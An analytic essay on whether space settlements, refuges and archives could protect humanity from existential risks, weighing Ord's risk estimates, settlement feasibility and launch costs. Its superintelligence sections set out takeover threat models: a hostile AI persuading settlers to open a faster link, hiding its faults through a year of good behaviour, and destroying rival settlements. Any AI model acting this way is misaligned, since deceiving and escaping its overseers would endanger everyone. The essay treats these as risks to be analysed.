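In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits early enough to pass safely through what he called "the time of perils", and the others perish. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period, with existential risk staying high for several centuries and then falling to a low level if people survive.

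Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* explains why so much depends on this hypothesis. Suppose every future century is worth the same amount and each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four if *r* is 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth only a tenth of a century, because another disaster will probably follow soon.

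If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is again worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity is very unlikely to survive to the safe period. People who believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important must therefore also assume that the dangerous period will be short and the later period very safe.

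Sagan thought space settlement was the way to avoid extinction, and wrote that every surviving civilisation is "obliged to become spacefaring". Thorstad agrees that settlement could greatly reduce natural risks, but he argues that these risks are too small for this to matter much. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. He puts the risk from climate change, which settlement might also reduce, at 1 in 1,000. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that his largest single estimate is 1 in 10, for AI.

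Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over Earth and then be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He equally doubts that terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth couldn't get their germ to another planet. Settlements around other stars might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but people won't have many such settlements for millennia, too late to keep the time of perils short.

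Suppose a settlement removed all the risk from nature, from climate change and from nuclear war, which Ord also puts at 1 in 1,000. On Ord's estimates, total existential risk would fall from 16.7 to about 16.5 percent. If the settlement also halved the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, the total would fall to about 14.8 percent. Almost nine-tenths of that reduction would come from pandemics, so the benefit would depend far more on keeping disease from reaching Mars than on escaping an asteroid impact on Earth.

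Thorstad is right that a fall to 14.8 percent would not end the time of perils. But it could still be a good reason to build a settlement, because a measure can be worthwhile without making humanity safe forever. His argument is also weaker if Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is much too high, since the remaining dangers are more local.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that a superintelligence might end the perils by managing all the other risks, in which case humanity would not need settlements for that purpose. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) called the hypothesis "probably false", but his later paper says only that it lacks good support.

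### Refuges on Earth

Like a refuge on Earth, a settlement saves only the people inside it. If a pandemic killed everyone else, humanity would survive, but more than eight billion people would be dead. Preventing the pandemic would save them too, so prevention comes first for anyone who cares about people alive today. A refuge is for when prevention fails, and some refuges would be much cheaper than a city on Mars.

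In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argue that a good refuge must be isolated and self-sufficient. Their ideal refuge doesn't depend on Earth's surface, whether it is underground, underwater or in space.

A deep bunker with enough food could protect people from the dark, cold years after an asteroid impact, a supervolcano or a nuclear war. A thousand people would need roughly 2,300 tonnes of dry food for ten years, and buying it as grain and beans would cost about $1 million. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) gives a launch price of just over $900,000 a tonne, so sending the same weight into space would cost some $2 billion. Settlers would eventually grow their own food, but they would first have to launch the equipment to do it.

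Another big advantage of bunkers is that their occupants can come out. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would probably still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity, and Mars has none of these. In the scenario where most dangers are local, a bunker that saved its occupants half the time when everyone else died would reduce the risk of extinction to about 6.0 percent, slightly better than the 6.4 percent for the settlement that half depended on Earth.

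Remote islands offer the best protection against disease. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept ships out and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected steamship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. An island country that grows more food than it needs, such as New Zealand, might also survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. It would be less safe from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption that darkened skies worldwide.

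Submarines are harder to find than islands and are already at sea when a disaster begins. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water but usually carries only about three months of food. It could outlast the first wave of a pandemic, but not a volcanic winter. Most crews also have too few women to restart a population. In a nuclear war, submarines that carry missiles would be targets.

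In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubted that new refuges would add much, because government bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already give humanity some of this protection. A new refuge helps only in a disaster that kills everyone outside it, including these groups, but not the people inside. The same is true of a settlement on Mars, though a self-sufficient one would help in more disasters than a refuge on Earth.

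A second settlement would reduce the risk of extinction mainly if Earth stayed uninhabitable for longer than any bunker's supplies could last, or if a disease that is slow to show symptoms infected people before they sealed the doors. Settlers would already be months away from everyone else, so they would not need a warning to isolate themselves. Refuges on Earth also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or a world government that wanted to find the people inside.

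The comparison of costs changes if people go to Mars for reasons other than avoiding extinction. In *Security Among The Stars*, Chris expects curiosity, pride, profit and national rivalry to drive settlement, and wants people who worry about extinction to influence it early. If settlement happens this way, the hedge costs only the extra money needed to make a settlement independent of Earth, although that may be most of the total cost.

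### Archives off Earth

An archive preserves knowledge instead of people. On 1 December 2026 Elon Musk proposed keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars, etched in stone or something equally durable, according to Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026). Musk fears a new dark age in which people forget how to make modern technology, as he thinks western Europeans forgot Roman engineering. He named natural disasters, a world war and loss of control over AI as possible causes, according to Миронов's *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (2026).

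InternetUA calls the Roman comparison somewhat simplified, because crafts and engineering kept developing elsewhere in Europe and beyond. If anything, this supports keeping copies in many places. The article adds that Musk has no technical plan yet, and that digital files would be useless without the right devices and software. Engraved pages would avoid that problem, since a reader would need only a magnifying lens and some knowledge of the language.

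The Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit that builds long-term archives, warns that most of humanity's knowledge would be lost within ten years of a global catastrophe. This may be true of data on hard drives that nobody maintains, but printed books can last for centuries on a dry shelf. In February 2018 the foundation put discs containing Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels aboard the car that Musk launched towards the orbit of Mars. Fortune (2018) described the foundation's planned library as a kind of "off-site backup". A year later its co-founder Nova Spivack announced that a library of 30 million pages had reached the Moon (Spivack, 2019, *What's Your Moonshot?*), although the spacecraft carrying it had crashed on landing.

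Spivack told The Daily Dot that the foundation's approach is massive redundancy, so that if a comet or meteor destroys one copy, the others survive. The same reasoning underlies the formula for settlements, but it works better for archives because copies are cheap and don't need air or food.

Survivors of a catastrophe could reach a library on the Moon only if they still knew how to build rockets, and in that case they would need it much less. A few hundred engraved libraries spread across Earth's deserts and mountains would be more useful for rebuilding after a nuclear war or a pandemic, and far cheaper.

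Storing an archive on the Moon makes more sense if its intended readers are not human. In *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger consider what could be saved if humanity died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth. The archive might have to last 100 million years, and the Moon has no weather or moving continents to destroy it. They suggest burying the data there with samples of human DNA and marking the site with a pattern large enough to see from Earth. The next civilisation might then learn what killed humanity and perhaps bring humans back.

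## Whether distance would protect people from a hostile superintelligence

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had lunch with Elon Musk at Musk's rocket factory. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that people could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines might be such a disaster. In two of the three best-known accounts, he also warned that the machines could follow people to Mars.

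### Three accounts of a lunch

The account by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* does not include that warning. Musk listed world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

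In the New York Times version, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis replies that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. The investor Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major backer, retold the story in 2025. In his version, the two men were comparing whose project mattered more, and Hassabis said "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", according to UnHerd (2025).

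It is hard to know whether Hassabis was adding AI to Musk's list, which would be a reason to settle Mars sooner, or saying that AI could follow people there, which would make Mars no defence against it, because these accounts appeared more than ten years after the lunch. Isaacson and the Times reporters also disagree by two years about the date of a party where Musk quarrelled over AI with Larry Page of Google.

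Musk seems to have accepted the first conclusion for years. Maureen Dowd wrote in Vanity Fair in 2017 that he wanted a "bolt-hole" off Earth in case AI turned on humanity, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*. In March 2023 he speculated to Isaacson about how long people had to build a Mars colony before an AI apocalypse, and said getting there was "now far more pressing".

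Thiel says Musk lost faith in Mars in 2024 because he decided that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I. would follow you to Mars". The evidence for this is thin. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution* quotes Thiel as saying that he told Musk he would leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk replied that there was nowhere to go. Thiel inferred the part about Mars himself, at home two hours after dinner. He was also talking about Mars as a political alternative to America, which could fail even if the settlers were safe. Musk still told Fox News in May 2025 that colonising Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival, and in December 2026 he named loss of control over AI among his reasons for keeping archives there.

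### Signals, spacecraft and machines already there

A hostile AI could reach a settlement as a signal or on a spacecraft, or it could already be running on the settlers' own computers. Distance would delay a signal much less than a spacecraft.

| Destination | Signal, one way | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days (Apollo 11) |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–9 months |
| Jupiter | 33–54 minutes | 13 months to fly past (New Horizons), 5 years to enter orbit (Juno) |
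| Saturn | 1.1–1.5 hours | 3 years to fly past (Voyager 1), 7 years to enter orbit (Cassini) |
| Uranus | 2.4–2.9 hours | 8.5 years to fly past (Voyager 2) |
| Neptune | About 4 hours | 12 years to fly past (Voyager 2) |

Signal delay prevents an attacker on Earth from controlling distant machines in real time. Someone breaking into a computer on the Moon could see the result of each attempt in under three seconds. At Saturn, each attempt would take two or three hours, allowing roughly nine a day. That would badly hamper an attack by trial and error, but it would hardly affect a program that could work out its next step on its own once it arrived.

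Settlers could also keep the link slow. If the hostile AI's program filled a terabyte, sending it would take about 15 days at 6 megabits a second, the top rate at which NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter sends data home. It would take a year and a half at the 166 kilobits a second that Cassini reached from Saturn, and 250 years at one kilobit a second. But even the slowest of these links could carry about 20 words of text a second, enough for the AI to persuade somebody to open a faster one.

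The flight time of today's rockets rules out a sudden attack and gives settlers warning if they are watching, but a superintelligence might have faster rockets. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. No present engine could reach that speed, but the energy required is only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. The probe would reach Saturn in less than a week. If it hit something without slowing down, it would release almost as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

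A hostile AI might not have to start from the ground. In June 2026 Musk's company SpaceX unveiled a satellite that serves as an orbital data centre, and it plans a constellation of up to a million of them. It hopes eventually to make parts on the Moon and launch AI satellites from there into deep space. Ivliev thinks these plans may well fail. If they succeed, a hostile AI could use computers and factories already off Earth.

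Neither delay would protect settlers from the third route. A few thousand settlers would have too much work to do themselves, so they would probably let software, most of it written on Earth, run much of their air, water and power systems. If that software contained a hostile AI, they would have brought it with them. Even settlers who brought only trustworthy machines could build a dangerous one later, and a sealed settlement could not get outside help.

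### Rendall's hermit settlements

Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* responds to Ord's claim that the risk from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets. Its first premise is that a harmful signal needs someone to receive it. This is true, but it doesn't cover spacecraft. One reader objected that a machine trying to kill people could send a probe instead, which is far easier than sending a human colony.

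Rendall next argues that if there were many settlements, some would cut contact. Their founders might have religious, moral or aesthetic reasons for leaving Earth's civilisation, or might want to preserve humanity from this danger. He thinks even ten settlements within the solar system would give a reasonable chance that some would cut contact. This is believable because religious groups have often moved somewhere remote to be left alone, although most of them kept trading with their neighbours.

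Rendall admits that staying out of contact is harder. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in. He suggests that some settlements could use their own superintelligence to block communication. That might work, but it would replace the risk from outside messages with the risk from a superintelligence inside the settlement. He also suggests that some settlers might renounce modern technology or fall back to Neolithic conditions, but without modern technology they would suffocate anywhere in the solar system except Earth.

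He then argues that a machine would need "a strange set of motives" to attack a community of hermits, and that it would have to project power across a huge distance against people who could see it coming. Scholars of war disagree about whether attackers or defenders generally have the advantage, but he thinks most who find the question useful favour defenders.

The reader replies with the best objection to the whole argument, asking why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact with outsiders. If it would leave them alone, humanity survives on Earth and doesn't need a settlement to avoid extinction. If it has a reason to kill them, such as wanting to turn everything available into computing power, that reason probably applies to a colony on Pluto too. The colony would also be easier to destroy, because its people would depend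 on a fragile habitat. Pluto isn't very far away either, since today's spacecraft can get there in about ten years.

This reply is incomplete, however, because the machine might kill the islanders without meaning to, for example by heating the planet or using up its oxygen. Such side effects would be confined to Earth, so a space settlement would be useful if the machine were indifferent to people.

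Finally, Rendall points out that only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Suppose ten settlements cut contact and each has a 10 percent chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent. But all ten would face the same attacker, and a method that worked against one might work against the rest. If there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker has a method that defeats all ten, the chance that at least one survives falls to 33 percent. If the ten always survive or fail together, it is 10 percent, the same as for a single settlement.

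The settlements could also endanger one another. If each of ten settlements had an independent 5 percent chance of building a hostile superintelligence, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. People who settled in space to isolate themselves would need protection from other settlements as much as from Earth.

A settlement could be worth having even if it had only a small chance of surviving a hostile superintelligence. If all of Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI came from scenarios that threatened everyone on Earth, a settlement with a 5 percent chance of outlasting the superintelligence would reduce that risk by half a percentage point. On his figures, that is more than twice the benefit of complete protection against natural disasters, climate change and nuclear war combined. This assumes that the settlement exists before the superintelligence does.

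### A silent settlement on a moon of Saturn

Suppose 5,000 people live under the ice of Rhea, an airless moon of Saturn about 1,500 kilometres across. They make everything they need. A superintelligence has just killed everyone on Earth. The settlers have destroyed their radios, so it can't send them messages, but it knows where they are because their founders left records behind and the heat of their reactors shows up against the cold surface.

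Suppose first that the machine is indifferent to people. Its goal is to prove a finite list of theorems, and its waste heat makes Earth too hot for anyone to survive, even in a bunker. Settlers in space would survive only because of their distance from Earth. But they would be less safe if the machine's goal were to prove as many theorems as possible, because it would soon need more computers and could expand into space to build them.

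A superintelligence seeking resources would target Mercury before Saturn's moon Rhea, because Mercury has plenty of metal and gets about 600 times as much sunlight per square metre. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how quickly an advanced civilisation could dismantle Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and use the collected energy to mine faster. They would take Mercury apart in about 31 years. After that, roughly six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy the probes could ever reach, which is more than a hundred million even at half the speed of light.

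The settlers might therefore have decades before anything arrived. Whether anything ever did would depend on what the machine cared about besides resources. Rhea contains less than a millionth of the matter in the planets, so a machine that valued human survival even slightly could spare it and give up very little. Musk hopes for something like this. He told Isaacson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity as an interesting part of it. A machine that gave people no weight at all would eventually take Rhea for the little matter it would add.

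A superintelligence that wants no rivals would target Rhea first. The settlers couldn't threaten it themselves, but they could build another superintelligence, which nothing else in the solar system could do. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes the same logic between alien civilisations. If two civilisations meet only once and neither knows how the other behaves, the prisoner's dilemma favours destroying the other. Attacking Rhea with a hundred of the 10-kilogram projectiles would take only about as much energy as the electricity the world now uses in 20 minutes. Deep ice might stop one projectile, but it would be less likely to stop a hundred.

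Silence would make the settlers' position worse here. Countries that distrust each other can exchange inspectors, but settlers who have destroyed their radios can't show anyone that their computers are harmless. The superintelligence that Rendall suggests as a guard would be what this attacker feared. If the settlers gave up powerful computers instead, they would be less of a threat, but they might not notice the projectiles until it was too late.

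Distance therefore protects people best against a superintelligence that would not seek them out. That protection has some value, because a machine could kill everyone on Earth without hating anyone. But settlers can't choose which kind of machine they face, and they might not be able to tell which kind it is until it has begun dismantling Mercury.

### Whether machines would spread at all

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether machine intelligence would want to expand into space. Both address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such an old galaxy. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argues that civilisations will increasingly leave large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI may see no point in spreading across the galaxy if the main motives for doing so are irrational, such as prestige or romance.

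Ivliev replies that expansion can be rational for more ordinary reasons. Copies of a civilisation's knowledge around other stars would insure it against disaster, and probes could study places that telescopes can't. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years, so a civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. At 1 percent of the speed of light, probes could cross the whole galaxy in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of its age. Ivliev expects such probes to spread quietly and in controlled numbers, since probes that copied themselves without limit would endanger their makers too. Ellery also considers self-copying probes a rational strategy, whether the sender wants knowledge or defence.

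We see no sign of alien civilisations, but this is consistent with both Popov's view and Ivliev's. If Popov is right, old machine civilisations may exist but have stayed at home. Ivliev thinks they probably never arose within reach of the solar system. The researcher John Smart has proposed instead that advanced civilisations turn inward to ever denser computation, which would make them something like the indifferent machine.

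Ivliev is more convincing about motives, because insurance is useful to almost any goal and the probes are very cheap. But even if Popov were right, settlers on Rhea would have little reason to feel safe, because he is writing about journeys of thousands of years between stars, and Saturn is far closer. A machine with no interest in the galaxy might still want Mercury's metal, or want to be sure that nobody nearby was building a competitor. Both writers also describe machines that help to run a civilisation, and a machine that had just destroyed its makers might have quite different aims.

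### Disasters short of a takeover

AI could do terrible harm without trying to take over the world. A faulty warning system might start a nuclear war, or a badly designed system might bring down a continent's power grids. Distance would offer protection in these cases because no AI would be hunting for survivors. A Mars settlement that could live without supplies from Earth would survive most of them, and the Moon might also be far enough away.

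Shared software is the main exception. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but a settlement on Mars that installed updates as they arrived would have received it within 22 minutes. In a habitat where computers control the air, the same mistake could kill people.

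The settlers could protect themselves by installing each program only after people on Earth had used it for a year, so that they would see most of its faults before it could hurt them. Apart from leaving them a year behind, this would have few drawbacks, and they could stay in contact with everyone. The delay would help less against a hostile AI that deliberately behaved well for a year.

Distance also does little to prevent a slower loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better or cost less, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This can happen within a settlement without any signal or spacecraft arriving from Earth. A settlement short of workers might reach that point before Earth did.

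## Whether a self-sufficient settlement could be built in time

People might live on another world for many decades before their settlement became self-sufficient. Elon Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX could build a city on the Moon in under ten years, and that one on Mars would take more than twenty. He did not say when either city could become self-sufficient.

### What settlers would have to make

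Air and water are probably the easiest needs to meet on Mars. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water, and settlers could replace what they lose by melting ice. They could extract oxygen from the Martian air, which is mostly carbon dioxide. An experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover did this between 2021 and 2023, producing up to 12 grams an hour, about a third of what one person needs.

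Food is harder, because a small sealed farm has no ocean or large atmosphere to even out its fluctuations. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona covering 1.3 hectares. Over the next 16 months oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, because microbes in the rich soil used it up faster than the plants replaced it, and outsiders had to pump more in. Volunteers at Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing did better in 2017 and 2018. In crews of four, they took turns living there for a total of 370 days, recycled nearly all their air and water, and grew most of their food. But both projects got their electricity and spare parts from outside.

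On Mars, electricity could come from reactors or solar panels, though the planet gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth and dust storms can dim it for weeks. Settlers who expected no more deliveries would eventually have to make their own solar panels, or mine and process uranium. They would also need to make medicines. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2024 that 54 of the 91 medicines on the space station expire within three years.

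Computer chips may be the hardest product for a settlement to make. The machines that print the most advanced chips have more than 100,000 parts each, from thousands of suppliers, but settlers could run a water pump with a much cruder chip. In 2021 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, although he used second-hand industrial equipment and bought his materials. Settlers could also bring a stockpile. If each of 10,000 people wore out a kilogram of chips a year, a century's supply would weigh 1,000 tonnes, or about ten loads of SpaceX's Starship rocket. They would still have to make their own chips to be self-sufficient, but the stockpile would give them a long time to learn how.

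These needs also depend on one another. A new pump needs a motor, the motor needs copper wire and magnets, and the machine tool that shapes the parts needs a computer chip. A settlement that made 99 percent of its supplies by weight could still die out if it lacked a few kilograms of seals or catalysts.

### From 22 people to a billion

Estimates of the smallest workable settlement range from 22 people to a billion, mostly because they measure different things. In 2023, researchers at George Mason University arrived at 22 by simulating a Martian mining outpost that received regular supplies from Earth. Their figure is the number of people needed to staff the outpost, which would be no use as a hedge because it would depend on Earth.

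Other population estimates are based on genetics. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 people could avoid serious inbreeding on a 6,300-year voyage to another star if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 people, so that a starship's population would stay healthy even after a disaster on board. Frozen sperm and embryos could reduce both numbers.

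Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, asked instead how many people it would take to do all the work. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) compares the hours settlers have with the hours of work they need to do to survive, including life support, energy, industry, building and social life. Each person's share of the work shrinks as the group grows, because one furnace or reactor can serve many people, an effect Salotti calls the sharing factor. The minimum is the smallest group with enough time to do the work, which he roughly estimates at 110 people for Mars.

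A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each settler can work 2,000 hours a year and needs 1,000 of them for food, care and other personal needs. Suppose the settlement also needs 110,000 hours a year for shared equipment, whatever its size. Each settler has 1,000 hours to spare, so the minimum population is 110. It would rise to 1,100 if the shared work took ten times as long, or if personal needs took 1,900 hours instead of 1,000. Less than doubling the estimate of personal work, for example because farming on Mars proved harder than expected, could therefore raise the minimum tenfold.

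Musk's figure of a million people is for a city with an industrial base. His test is whether the city would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. In 2010, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that maintaining all present-day technology, a harder task, would take between 100 million and a billion people.

The population a settlement would need to serve as a hedge depends on how simple the technology for staying alive on Mars can be. Settlers don't need airliners or the latest phones, so Stross's figure is probably far too high. Salotti's looks too low, because 110 people could hardly include a surgeon, a chemist, a chip-maker and a reactor engineer, and a replacement for each. Iceland has nearly 400,000 people and imports most of its machinery and medicines. Trade is cheaper, so this is only weak evidence that Iceland couldn't make them itself, but nobody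 has shown that a community of that size could.

### Children, and the case for waiting

No human has conceived or given birth in space. In 1979 Soviet scientists put male and female rats together in orbit, and none of the females gave birth. On later missions, rats that were pregnant at launch had normal litters after landing. In 2023 Japanese researchers reported that mouse embryos had developed for four days on the space station. These experiments took place in near-weightlessness, but Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity and the Moon has 17 percent. Nobody has raised a mammal from conception to adulthood at either level.

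Radiation is also a danger, but settlers would know how to reduce it. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface. Over a pregnancy, that is about 170 millisieverts, or some 35 times the American limit for pregnant radiation workers. A few metres of soil overhead would block most of the radiation, so families would probably live underground.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith give these gaps as a reason to delay settlement. They add that nobody has run a sealed ecosystem for a large population, and that space law is too vague to prevent conflict over the few best sites. They recommend spending years on research and improving the law before building a large settlement all at once, since a small one would be fragile and might not provide adequately for children born there. They also doubt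 that Mars would be a better refuge from near-term disasters than a badly damaged Earth.

In *The New World on Mars* (2024), Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, instead expects a small base to grow step by step into cities. He thinks people learn to live in a new place by living there. He argues that a shortage of workers would make settlers unusually inventive, and that they could pay for imports by selling their inventions to Earth.

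Zubrin's approach makes sense for machinery, since engineers can learn a lot from a greenhouse that fails on Mars. It is much harder to defend for pregnancy, where the failure would be a sick child who never agreed to the experiment. Researchers could first answer part of the question of whether pregnancy there would be safe by breeding several generations of mice in a rotating spacecraft that imitates Martian gravity, which would take a few years and need no settlement. Human evidence would take much longer. If the first child were born on Mars in 2045, no one would know until about 2070 whether someone who grew up there could have healthy children.

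### Vinge's test of launch prices

In 2007 Vinge noted that launching a kilogram to low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had in 1980. He urged people to reject any large programme for sending humans into space unless it first aimed to cut launch costs by at least a factor of ten. He argued that high prices limited what crews could take and forced engineers to make everything extremely light and reliable. With cheap launches, settlers could bring ordinary heavy machinery and plenty of spares.

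A tenfold cut means $500 to $1,000 per kilogram, or roughly $800 to $1,600 in 2026 money. Whether anyone has achieved it depends on whether one counts the price customers pay or the launch company's own cost. Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites as Falcon 9 Prices Climb* (2026) gives both for the Falcon 9. For Starship, Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, takes a price from a customer's annual report. Live in the Future reports the analyst Tim Farrar's estimate of the cost of a Starship discarded after one flight, and Musk's target for one that is reused many times.

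| Rocket | Per launch | Load assumed | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, price | $74 million | 17.5 tonnes | $4,200 |
| Falcon 9, SpaceX's own cost | about $15 million | 17.5 tonnes | $860 |
| Starship, price to one customer | $90 million | 100–150 tonnes | $600–900 |
| Starship used once, estimated cost | $100 million | 100 tonnes | $1,000 |
| Starship fully reused, target cost | $10 million | 100 tonnes | $100 |

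The load of 17.5 tonnes is about what Falcon 9 carries when its booster flies back for reuse. Small customers who share a rocket pay more, from about $6,000 per kilogram according to Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?*

Falcon 9 fails Vinge's test on price but roughly passes on its cost to SpaceX, if the $15 million figure is right. Cost matters more for a company that wants to build its own settlement. Zou and Burch report in *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* that SpaceX's prospectus gives a figure of $1,400 per kilogram for the larger Falcon Heavy, which would also pass. But they warn that such figures divide the price by the rocket's maximum theoretical payload, and few customers have 64 tonnes to launch at once.

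Vinge hoped that governments or big companies would speed up progress by promising steady business to anyone who reached a certain launch price. SpaceX created that business itself with Starlink, its satellite internet service. Zou and Burch explain that Starlink keeps SpaceX's rockets flying even when other customers are scarce.

Starship is close to working but unproven as a cheap rocket. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, despite losing an engine on the way up. On the next flight, in November, the ship spent most of a day in orbit and released 26 satellites. It then returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught the ship for the first time (Xinhua 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*). The booster came down in the sea. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights (Smith 2026, *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*). Musk expects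 to refly both stages around the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027 (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

In August, SpaceX forecast that Starship would fly at least once a day within about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). Starship's two orbital flights were 46 days apart.

Sending a Starship to Mars also costs more than launching it to orbit, because a ship bound for the Moon or Mars has to refuel in orbit from tankers. Nobody yet knows how many tanker flights even a Moon landing will take (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*). Musk has said that a self-sustaining Mars city would need about a million tonnes of cargo. If each ship lands 100 tonnes and needs ten tankers, the city would require 110,000 launches, which would take about 300 years at one a day or 30 years at ten a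 day. The launches would cost $1.1 trillion at the target price of $10 million each, or $9.9 trillion at $90 million each.

### A city on the Moon or on Mars

SpaceX filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May, before selling shares to the public. In an amended version from 1 June, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX argues that living on one planet exposes humanity to threats it can't control, and that moving beyond Earth would ensure "species-level redundancy". It describes a Moon base as a stepping stone to a civilisation on Mars. The company has also tied part of Musk's pay to the plan. According to Fortune (2026), he gets one award of shares only if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people.

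SpaceX is more cautious when describing risks to investors. According to *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, 2026), an earlier version of the filing warned that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never become commercially viable.

*Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes Musk as saying on 8 February that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon and would begin on a Mars city in about five to seven years. Not long before, he had planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. He changed the plan because engineers can launch to the Moon every ten days but must wait 26 months between launches to Mars, so they would learn from their mistakes much sooner on the Moon.

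| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to launch | About every 10 days | Every 26 months |
| Journey, according to Musk | 2 days | 6 months |
| Gravity | 17% of Earth's | 38% of Earth's |
| Length of day | 29.5 Earth days | 24.7 hours |
| Water | Ice in dark craters near the poles | Ice across much of the planet |
| Carbon and nitrogen | Very scarce | Available from the air |

The Moon is a better place to start than Mars but probably a worse backup. Settlers would need carbon to grow plants and to make plastics, medicines and methane, the fuel that Starship burns. Lunar rock contains plenty of oxygen, but Musk concedes that fuel is relatively scarce on the Moon. Settlers there would have to recycle their carbon and nitrogen almost perfectly, while settlers on Mars could replace what they lost.

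Being close to Earth is also a weakness. A two-day journey is shorter than the time many infections take to cause symptoms, so an infected passenger could arrive looking healthy. A missile could make the trip almost as quickly. A city that can get a spare part within two weeks also has little reason to learn to make it. Martian settlers might have to wait more than two years for one, so they would need large stocks and good workshops from the start.

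Even on Musk's timetable, the lunar city would be built around 2036 and the Martian one after 2046, while several forecasters expect superhuman AI by about 2028. The Martian city would also come after 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. A "self-growing" city may not be self-sufficient, so a self-sufficient settlement would probably take longer still. A fifty-year pause in AI development might allow enough time to build one, but a pause of five or ten years would not.

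### Garrett's argument from a silent sky

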